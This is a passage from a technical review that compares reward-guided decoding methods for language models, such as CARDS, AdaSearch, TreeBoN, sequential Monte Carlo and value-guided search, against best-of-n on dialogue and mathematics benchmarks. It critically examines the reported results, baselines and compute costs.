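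| Base model | Method | Model calls per response | Minutes | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Unguided | – | – | 5.26 | 6.49 |
| Llama 7B | Best-of-20 | 2,580 | 235 | 5.80 | 6.55 |
| Llama 7B | ARGS | 5,248 | 239 | 5.82 | 6.68 |
| Llama 7B | CARDS | 873 | 76 | 6.28 | 7.14 |
| Mistral 7B | Unguided | – | – | 7.05 | 7.89 |
| Mistral 7B | Best-of-20 | 2,580 | 237 | 7.45 | 7.79 |
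| Mistral 7B | ARGS | 5,248 | 244 | 7.57 | 7.92 |
| Mistral 7B | CARDS | 576 | 48 | 7.65 | 8.05 |

Both judges rated CARDS highest, and it used a quarter to a third as many model calls as best-of-20. This is good evidence for longer blocks, although the Mistral differences are small and have no error ranges.

The difference in running time is less informative. Best-of-20 took 55 milliseconds per generated token, which suggests that the model wrote the 20 responses one after another. Writing them in parallel would take far less time.

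CARDS is harder to run in parallel because blocks for different prompts end at different points. Li and colleagues tried using average entropy to end all the blocks in a batch together. With four prompts per batch, GPT-4's rating of Mistral's outputs fell from 7.66 to 7.48, close to the 7.45 for best-of-20, and the number of generated tokens rose by 63%.

The reward scores also depend heavily on which reward model is used for scoring. CARDS raised Mistral's average from 5.05 to 12.49 when responses were scored with the reward model that guided generation. When they were scored with the reward model used for Llama, CARDS raised the average only from 6.05 to 6.14, and ARGS lowered it to 2.05. Li and colleagues caution that different reward models have slightly different preferences, but this gap suggests that much of the 7.44-point gain was specific to one reward model. Llama's responses improved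 more when scored with the other reward model, rising from 1.58 to 3.89 on Mistral's.

In another test, Li and colleagues ended blocks at full stops instead of at points of high entropy. Mistral's GPT-4 rating rose from 7.66 to 7.80 and its reward from 12.17 to 13.44, so complete sentences may be slightly better units to score than shorter phrases. However, using them required generating 55% more tokens.

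#### Why the responses become similar

Repeated selection may explain why CARDS responses to the same prompt overlapped so heavily in the FaRMA experiments. In the Llama experiment by Li and colleagues, CARDS generated about 6.5 tokens for every token it kept, and each response had about six blocks, averaging 21 tokens each. If the decoder accepts one block in 6.5, it can make a favoured block up to 6.5 times as likely. Over six blocks, it can make a favoured response about 75,000 times as likely, whereas best-of-20 can make a response at most 20 times as likely.

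### More candidates for the opening

AdaSearch, by Quamar and colleagues, is blockwise best-of-n in which the number of candidates changes from block to block. In their illustration, a decoder generating a four-block response with 12 candidate blocks in total can sample three for each position, or six for the first, then three, two and one. They call the second schedule "decay" and argue that a response's opening matters most.

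The AdaSearch experiments used eight models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and 300 prompts per dataset. GPT-4.1 judged each method's responses against unguided ones. AdaSearch and best-of-30 had the same compute budget.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSearch | Llama 3.1 8B, best-of-30 | Mistral 7B, AdaSearch | Mistral 7B, best-of-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH dialogue | 78.0% | 68.7% | 80.1% | 76.7% |
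| HarmfulQA (harmful requests) | 89.4% | 75.4% | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| IMDb (positive film reviews) | 90.0% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.0% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 53.7% |

AdaSearch had a higher win rate than best-of-n in every combination of model and dataset except Pythia 6.9B on GSM8K, or 31 of 32. These win rates come from comparing each method separately with unguided text, so they don't measure how often AdaSearch would beat best-of-n in a direct comparison.

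Quamar and colleagues also compared responses from Llama 3.1 8B with those from Llama 405B on HH dialogue. The smaller model won 42.0% of the time without guidance, 42.7% with best-of-n and 71.1% with AdaSearch. Best-of-n had beaten unguided responses 69% of the time, so its gain of only 0.7 points against the larger model is odd and raises doubts about the baseline.

The results also leave unclear whether any improvement comes from the blocks or the schedule. In Quamar and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek 7B, blocks with an even schedule had an average reward-model score of 0.20 on harmful requests, against 0.21 for best-of-n, and 0.29 on mathematics, against 0.31. The decay schedule scored 0.23 and 0.31 on those two tasks. On film reviews, both schedules scored 0.99 and best-of-n scored 0.97. The differences are tiny and come from one model, but they give no sign that blocks alone consistently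 beat best-of-n.

Quamar and colleagues justify the decay schedule on the grounds that reward variance falls after the first block, but this argument is incomplete. Their measurements imply standard deviations of 1, 0.73 and 0.5 for the first, second and fourth blocks. If the third is 0.6 and the gains from each block add up, the even schedule gains 2.40 and the decay schedule 2.23. The decay schedule gains less because it samples only one candidate for the last block, so selection can't improve that block. If it does better in practice, a good opening must also improve the blocks that follow it. That is plausible for harmful requests, where the first few words often determine whether the model refuses.

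### Keeping several prefixes alive

CARDS and AdaSearch commit to one prefix after every block. TreeBoN, by Qiu and colleagues, keeps many. In the standard setting, it works as follows:

1. The base model writes 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum response length.
2. A scorer ranks them, and the decoder keeps the best 32.
3. The base model continues each of the 32 in four different ways, which makes 128 again.
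4. The decoder repeats the scoring and continuation until there are 128 finished responses, and an ordinary reward model picks the best.

TreeBoN generates as many tokens as best-of-128, but it spends the later ones on prefixes that looked promising.

Because Qiu and colleagues distrust ordinary reward models on partial text, they score prefixes with a model fine-tuned by DPO. For each token, they take the logarithm of its probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability before fine-tuning. This has a connection to the soft value, the prefix score that would make guidance exact. If fine-tuning had reached the target distribution perfectly, the ratios for successive tokens would multiply to

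$$\prod_{t} \frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} = \exp\big(\beta\,[V_{\text{soft}}(p)-V_{\text{soft}}(\text{empty})]\big)$$

for a prefix p, because every intermediate soft value cancels. The sum of the log-ratios would then rank prefixes exactly as their soft values do. Qiu and colleagues got better results by giving earlier tokens more weight, which departs from this theory.

GPT-4 compared TreeBoN with best-of-128 on 100 prompts per dataset, with results averaged over three runs. With responses of up to 192 tokens and the better of two DPO models, TreeBoN won 65% of the time on TutorEval's textbook questions, 64% on AlpacaFarm instructions, and at least 60% on HH and UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, its solve rate was up to 9 percentage points higher than that of best-of-n.

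TreeBoN won 55% of the time against best-of-128 with 8 candidates and 6.3% of its compute. This result is uncertain because 55% would be only 1.7 standard errors above an even split even if the three runs gave 300 independent comparisons, and the runs probably reused the same prompts.

TreeBoN also needs a fine-tuned model to score prefixes, which gives it an advantage over best-of-128. Anyone who has such a model could sample from it directly or apply best-of-n to its responses. The comparison therefore shows that tree search can beat best-of-n from the original model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tree.

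Splitting the response into more, shorter blocks improved TreeBoN's win rate on AlpacaFarm at constant compute. Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks do worse, but their blocks were at most 32 tokens long, while TreeBoN's standard blocks in these experiments were 48 to 96 tokens long, so an intermediate length may be best.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

TreeBoN always discards the prefixes with the lowest scores. Sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method from the 1990s, also maintains a group of candidates but chooses among them at random, favoring those with higher weights. After each block, the decoder multiplies each candidate's weight by a factor that depends on its new score. It then resamples by drawing a new group of the same size from the current one, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Candidates with high weights get several copies, those with low weights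 often disappear, and all the weights become equal again.

Suppose four candidates have 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the total weight. Resampling four candidates from this group will produce an average of 2.8 copies of the first and 0.4 copies of each of the others. Decoders often resample only when the weights become too uneven, as measured by the effective sample size. This is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, or 1/(0.49 + 0.03) ≈ 1.9 here, so the four candidates are equivalent to about two equally weighted ones.

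The weights can also correct for mistaken prefix scores by the time a response is finished. For example, each block can multiply a candidate's weight by exp(β × the change in score since the previous block). If a response scores 0.5, then 1.2, then 2 when finished, the factors at β = 1 multiply to e^0.5 × e^0.7 × e^0.8 = e^2, which depends only on the final score. If the first two scores were −40 and 300 instead, the product would be the same. With enough candidates, the results approach the target distribution whatever the prefix scores were. But with only 16, a candidate that scored −40 would almost certainly disappear at the first resampling. Bad prefix scores still waste candidates, much as they slow down the backtracking walk of Rohatgi and colleagues.

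#### Sampling with lookahead

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds lookahead to sequential Monte Carlo. After resampling, the method picks out duplicated candidates with low rewards and proposes a new final block for each. The base model writes two trial continuations from the old version and two from the new one, and the decoder uses the rewards along those continuations to decide whether to switch. Like the soft value, the trials estimate how good the future of each prefix is, but they do so without training a value function.

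This method's target distribution differs from the usual one. It favours text that is already likely under the base model and can include rewards for prefixes as well as for the finished text. Unless those prefix rewards are defined as changes in score, the weights do not remove their influence at the end.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used 16 candidates. For mathematics (MATH500) and science questions (GPQA), they used 512-token blocks and scored them with process reward models. For HumanEval's programming tasks, they used 64-token blocks and based the reward on running unit tests and checking syntax. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that had been used to fine-tune the models on mathematics.

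| Task and base model | Base | Best-of-n | Sequential Monte Carlo | With lookahead | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 60.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 53.7 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 41.5 | 43.3 | 62.8 | 78.1 | 52.4 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 68.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
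| MATH500, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 36.2 | 42.0 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8 | 28.2 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.4 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 34.3 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 39.9 |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 33.3 | 33.8 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 33.3 |

The two versions of sequential Monte Carlo can be compared directly because they use the same rewards, block lengths and number of candidates. Lookahead added 9 to 15 percentage points on HumanEval but required extra computation. The method scored slightly below GRPO on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and below low-temperature sampling, which solved 43.0%, on GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B.

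The lead over best-of-n is much less informative. The best-of-n results come from earlier work on sampling without rewards, and in the paper's own compute comparison, best-of-n returns the program with the highest probability under the base model, so it had no access to the unit tests. If every HumanEval problem were equally hard for Qwen2.5-7B, at least one of 16 samples would be correct 99.8% of the time, and a selector that ran the tests could find it. Problems vary in difficulty, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 60.9%. If the tests that guide sequential Monte Carlo also score the final programs, it has the further advantage of checking its output against them during generation.

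The same problem affects the compute comparison, which covers 82 HumanEval tasks. Best-of-n levelled off at 73%, while sequential Monte Carlo with lookahead kept improving and reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. Best-of-n could hardly keep improving, because extra samples only helped it find more probable programs, not more correct ones. But sequential Monte Carlo without lookahead also levelled off at 73%, even though it had access to the rewards. That is better evidence that the trial continuations were worth the compute they used.

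### Whether single-token scoring was the weak point

The dialogue experiments by Mudgal and colleagues are the most direct test of block length because they used the same scorers for single tokens and blocks. Tokenwise guidance did little, while blocks helped substantially, which supports the critics' view that these scorers are unreliable for individual tokens. The later methods are also designed to work around this problem. CARDS scores text only at the end of a phrase, TreeBoN replaces the ordinary reward model for partial text, and *Sampling for Quality* uses blocks of at least 64 tokens and looks past a weak block before replacing it.

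Choosing one token at a time can still work. GenARM does this with a reward model designed to score next tokens, and it beat best-of-16 on general instructions. Failures are more likely to come from combining single-token choices with a scorer that cannot distinguish between candidates for the next token.

The critics' other claim, that choosing among finished answers works as well or better, is weaker against methods that score longer blocks. CARDS beat best-of-20 with the same reward model and fewer model calls, and AdaSearch nearly always had a higher win rate than best-of-30 at equal compute. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because these results come from the methods' own developers and the equal-compute dialogue test by Mudgal and colleagues was a tie. Block scoring can also be combined with best-of-n. TreeBoN uses partial scores only to decide which responses to complete, then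 makes an ordinary best-of-n choice among 128 finished responses.

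## Tests against best-of-n in mathematical reasoning

A guided method's score on dialogue depends heavily on which reward model or judge rates the responses. Mathematics avoids most of this problem because a program can check a solution's final answer against the known one. Accuracy has a meaningful zero, and a method can't raise it by exploiting weaknesses in the model that guides it. A selector's accuracy also can't exceed the share of problems with at least one correct sample, so that share shows how much the selector could still improve.

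Final-answer accuracy doesn't detect faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of solutions with correct answers by hand. A substantial share contained mistaken steps, and the share was larger on harder problems.

### Guidance by reasoning step

Language models usually solve mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning in steps. A process reward model scores each step, so the decoder can choose between candidate steps instead of candidate tokens. Researchers have tested several ways of using these scores:

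- Greedy search is blockwise best-of-n with one reasoning step per block.
- Beam search keeps several partial solutions, as it does with tokens, but samples a few next steps for each instead of trying every possibility.
- Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial solutions over many rounds. Each round follows a promising branch, adds a step and has the base model finish the solution. The score of the finished solution then updates the average for every prefix on that branch, and these averages steer later rounds.
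- Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution found so far, wherever it is in the tree.

Best-of-n can use the same process reward model by combining each solution's step scores into a single number, such as the last score, the lowest score or their product.

### Results on 23 benchmarks

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared all of these methods in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, using the same two models throughout. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model from 2024, generated the solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that Zhang and colleagues developed for mathematics, scored them. The benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME, a difficult American high-school contest.

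The table gives average accuracy, with every benchmark counting equally. The p-values come from paired Wilcoxon tests against best-of-8 across the benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | p-value | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 8 samples correct | 79.8% | – | 82 |
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% | – | 82 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 0.010 | 82 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes | 71.9% | 0.189 | 210 |
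| Greedy search, 6 candidates | 71.6% | 0.043 | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates | 71.2% | 0.039 | 187 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 0.987 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | under 0.001 | 652 |

Best-of-8 had the highest average, but beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse. Greedy search was significantly worse, but only barely. Cinquin and colleagues made 15 such comparisons, all against the method that had turned out best, and the two greedy results would not remain significant after correcting for this. Apart from best-first search, the search methods were about as accurate as best-of-8, but most of them generated far more tokens. Beam search generated 2.6 times as many as best-of-8, and Monte Carlo tree search generated 11 times as many.

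Greedy search with six candidates is the exception in token use, because it generated about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8. A fair comparison would use best-of-5 or best-of-6, which might score slightly below 72.7%. This experiment therefore doesn't establish that greedy search performs worse than best-of-n when both generate the same number of tokens.

Monte Carlo tree search has a low average because of a single benchmark. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, it scored 31.7%, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. On the other 22 benchmarks it averaged 73.0%, slightly above the 72.6% for best-of-8. Even best-first search scored 54.6% on MMLU-STEM, so a technical fault is a plausible explanation for the 31.7% score. The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, which limits the effect of one very low score, so the p-value is high despite the 1.5-point gap in averages.

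Best-first search failed mostly because it often didn't finish. Only 53% of its searches reached a final answer.

Searching more thoroughly for high-scoring steps did not help. Greedy search was no more accurate with 20 candidates than with six. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling candidates until the expected improvement in the best score is less than a penalty for drawing another sample. It reached 70.5% with a constant penalty and 71.4% with one that rose as the budget ran out. The 79.8% figure shows that the base model did write correct solutions, so they attribute the problem to the scorer, which did not rank those solutions highly.

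However, that figure somewhat overstates the room for improvement because several of the benchmarks are multiple choice. With four options, eight random guesses include the right one 90% of the time, and no scorer can reliably recognise a lucky guess from the reasoning that led to it.

### How reliable the step scores are

Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between the process reward model's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. They argue that this explains the results. Greedy search, which relies on every intermediate score, did worst among the methods that usually finished, while best-of-8 could use the last step's score alone. Their version of Monte Carlo tree search also scored only finished solutions.

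The fall in correlation is weaker evidence of bad scoring than it seems, because the base model's later choices limit even a perfect scorer, as with the earlier correlations between partial and final reward. Suppose that ten steps from the end, half of all prefixes have an 80% chance of leading to a correct answer and the other half have a 40% chance. A scorer that knew these chances exactly would have a correlation of

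$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}} = 0.41$$

with the outcome. The mix of problems also changes. Solutions averaged 9.7 steps, so only those longer than average have a step ten places from the end, and long solutions probably belong to harder problems.

The scores were also less reliable outside the process reward model's training data, which came from GSM8K and MATH. The last step's score had a correlation of 0.71 on MATH and 0.56 on GSM8K, but only 0.35 on Minerva Math and 0.14 on CARP, which were not in the training data. There were exceptions, such as SVAMP, a set of simple word problems also absent from the training data, where the correlation was 0.70. Correlations were low on every benchmark for steps more than about 30 from the end.

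Zhang and colleagues tested step scores directly on ProcessBench, a benchmark where the scorer must find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there is none. The table below shows F1 scores, which are high only if a model does well on solutions both with and without mistakes. The last column gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks when the same model chose the best of eight complete solutions.

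| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of sampled completions | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Human judgments of each step | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 64.9% |
| Filtered labels (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 67.6% |

All three models were worse at finding mistakes in solutions to the olympiad problems (the last two ProcessBench columns) than in solutions to school problems. The model trained on completions was very poor at finding mistakes on the hard problems, yet it chose finished solutions slightly better than the model trained on human judgments. Best-of-n can therefore do well with a scorer that would be a bad guide for individual steps. Neither of these two models beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

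This is partly because some process reward models respond mostly to the final answer. Four of the models Zhang and colleagues examined gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That suits best-of-n but doesn't help a decoder choose earlier steps.

### Correct steps and promising steps

The training labels also determine what a score means. Zhang and colleagues distinguish process reward models, which score the correctness of the current step, from value models, which predict whether the solution will reach the right answer. Suppose two candidate steps are both valid, but the base model solves the problem 20% of the time after the first and 60% after the second. A process reward model should score them equally, while a value model should score the second higher.

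Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. To label a step, they had a model complete the solution eight times, and counted the step as wrong only if every completion failed. They then discarded solutions where a second language model, checking the reasoning directly, placed the error at a different step. In their trial, this filter kept only about 40% of the data. It made the reward model better at detecting mistakes, but the model's scores are close to the best-case scores discussed earlier, because a good enough solver could finish almost any solution that contains no mistake so far, whether or not this base model is likely to.

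They also tried greedy search with eight candidates per step, using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model.

| Method | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| One sample | 57.4% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 62.5% |
| Greedy search, 7B process reward model | 63.5% |
| Greedy search, 72B process reward model | 66.6% |
| Best-of-8, 72B outcome reward model | 66.5% |

Cinquin and colleagues cite these results as evidence that greedy search is generally inferior to best-of-n. Greedy search did do worse with a 7B scorer, but best-of-8 used a scorer ten times larger. When both methods used 72B scorers, they tied while generating about the same number of tokens. Those two scorers were different models, one trained to score steps and the other to score whole solutions. The difference probably matters little, because their results were within 0.4 points of each other when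 both were used to choose the best of eight solutions from another base model.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that value models would suit search better, because the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer.

### Value-guided search

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied this approach to reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Steps are hard to define in such text because a response may contain hundreds of line breaks, many in the middle of a thought.

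To train the value model, Wang and colleagues had four models of different sizes write a total of 14 partial solutions to each problem, then cut each one at four random points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, completed each of the resulting prefixes. Dropping problems that no completion had solved left 2.5 million examples. From each token of a completion, the value model learned to predict whether the response would end up correct, wrong or unfinished. Its score estimates the expected reward if the small reasoning model writes the rest.

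The beam search works over blocks of 4,096 tokens. With a budget of N responses, it keeps N/2 prefixes, writes two continuations of each and keeps the better half of those. For large budgets, it splits into several independent searches to preserve variety. A weighted majority vote then adds up the value scores of all finished solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

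The test problems came from AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) in 2024 and 2025, 120 problems in all. The next table compares scorers with the small reasoning model as the base model and a budget of 256. (The paper's abstract attributes the best result to a budget of 64, but its results table gives 256.)

| Scorer | Weighted vote, no search | Weighted vote after search |
|---|---|---|
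| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd process reward model, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

A single response scored 19.4%, and an unweighted majority vote scored 39.7%. The value model beat the unweighted vote by six points, of which 3.5 came from weighting finished solutions and only 2.5 from searching. The gain from searching amounts to three problems out of 120. It is larger than the typical variation between runs, which was 1.0 to 1.4 points, but could easily change with a different set of problems.

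Wang and colleagues also ran the search with blocks chosen at random, still using the value model for the final vote. Choosing blocks by value was more accurate across the budgets they tried. This is the clearest evidence that the scores of unfinished solutions were useful, because only the method of choosing blocks changed.

#### The match between training and use

The process reward model from the 23-benchmark study barely helped here, with or without search. Math-Shepherd didn't help much either, although its training labels, like the value model's, came from sampled completions. Predicting the outcome is therefore not enough. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models' long responses differed too much from the text these two reward models were trained on.

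Searching with the Bradley-Terry model surprisingly gained 1.7 points, although this is about as large as the variation between runs. The model was trained on the same kind of long reasoning as the value model, but only on complete responses, so Theorem 1 of Rashid and colleagues gives no assurance about its prefix scores.

The value model's own advantage shrank with stronger base models. With a 7B base model and a budget of 128, search scored 56.4% and an unweighted vote scored 50.5%. With a 14B model and a budget of 64, search scored 61.0% and the vote 59.6%, and on AIME 2025 search did worse than the vote, at 59.6% against 67.0%. Wang and colleagues think the larger models' reasoning may differ too much from the small model's completions, and they recommend training new value models for stronger base models.

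Some of the improvement in accuracy may come from more responses finishing within the token limit rather than from better mathematics. Up to half of the small reasoning model's responses reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, often without an answer. The value model had learned to detect responses that would reach the limit, and search reduced the average length from 12,793 tokens to 11,219.

#### Block length

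Wang and colleagues tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024, and blocks of 4,096 tokens were best at all three budgets they tested. A guided response of 11,219 tokens contains about three such blocks, so this search involves about three decisions per response. That is much closer to best-of-n, which involves one, than to tokenwise guidance, which involves one per token.

They estimate that scoring takes well under 1% of the compute used for generation. That looks too low, because a value model must read every token in the blocks it scores. By the usual count of two operations per parameter per token, a value model the same size as the base model needs about as many operations to read a token as the base model needs to write one, although reading is much faster because the tokens can be processed in parallel. The comparison with the weighted vote is still fair, since that method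 also scores every response, but the claimed savings over an unweighted vote, which needs no scoring, are less certain.

### Voting instead of choosing the top score

The final vote was essential. When Wang and colleagues ended the search by returning the highest-scoring solution instead, they didn't see the same benefit. Without any search, weighted voting also beat best-of-n at every budget.

A small example shows why voting might help. Suppose five solutions have these answers and scores:

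| Answer | Scores of solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 18 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Best-of-5 returns 15, and the weighted vote returns 12. If the 0.9 is a scoring error, it makes the best-of-5 result wrong but not the vote. Search can make such errors more common because the same value model also chooses the blocks, and it tends to select reasoning that it scores too highly. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a block with a serious algebra mistake scored 0.337, higher than blocks with more obvious faults. A vote benefits whenever search increases the share of solutions with the right answer, even if the top-scoring solution is wrong.

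Voting only works when answers can match exactly, which limits how far these results extend to dialogue or summaries. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at Databricks applied value-guided search outside mathematics, but to BrowseComp-Plus, a task with short factual answers. An agent must identify something, such as a person, from clues spread across about 100,000 documents. At each step, the agent wrote two candidates, such as search queries, summaries or answers, and a 4-billion-parameter value model trained on the agent's own attempts chose between them.

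Several of these searches ran in parallel, and a weighted vote combined their answers. The best accuracy was 70.4%, compared with about 57% for one unguided attempt. It was also higher than the accuracy of a method in which the agent reads the answers from several independent attempts and writes a final one. Weighted voting beat unweighted voting, and choosing the highest-scoring attempt did worse, as in mathematics.

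It is unclear how much guidance helps, because much of the 13-point improvement could come from voting. A guided attempt also takes roughly twice as much compute to generate as an unguided one, because the model writes two candidates at each step. The evaluation lacks a comparison with a weighted vote over twice as many unguided attempts, scored with the same value model.

### Hard problems and larger budgets

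In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already found that whether beam search or best-of-n does better depends on the compute budget and the problem. Beam search did better at small budgets, but its advantage shrank and often reversed as the budget grew. It helped on fairly hard problems but could reduce accuracy on easy ones, where it seemed to exploit the process reward model's errors. No method made much progress on the hardest problems. Snell and colleagues proposed choosing a method for each problem based on its estimated difficulty. Wang and colleagues instead used the same beam width and block length for every problem, which they consider more practical.

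The 23-benchmark study shows a hint of the same pattern. On GSM8K, best-of-8 and the two stronger search methods all scored between 96% and 97%. On the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, best-of-8 solved 9, beam search 14 and Monte Carlo tree search 15. The eight samples included a correct answer for only 13 problems, so the search methods found some correct answers that best-of-8 could not have returned. This fits the earlier coverage argument that guidance can help most when the base model rarely succeeds.

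Six extra problems out of 60 could be chance, and the search methods generated more text. Monte Carlo tree search generated as many tokens as about 87 samples per problem. Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-64 with the same base model and process reward model, which allows a rough comparison at a similar number of generated tokens. On AIME 2024, best-of-64 solved 20.0% of problems and Monte Carlo tree search solved 26.7%, a difference of two problems. On OlympiadBench, which has many more problems, best-of-64 solved 51.4% and Monte Carlo tree search solved 47.9%. The two papers may have used different sampling settings, but these figures show no consistent advantage for search.

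More recent results also suggest that extra candidates help more on harder problems. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested a new process reward model using beam search with a width of 4. On MATH500, accuracy was 68.8% with 4 candidate continuations, 70.5% with 8, and 70.0% with 12. On problems from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance examination, accuracy was lower but kept rising, from 55.6% to 58.5% to 59.3%.
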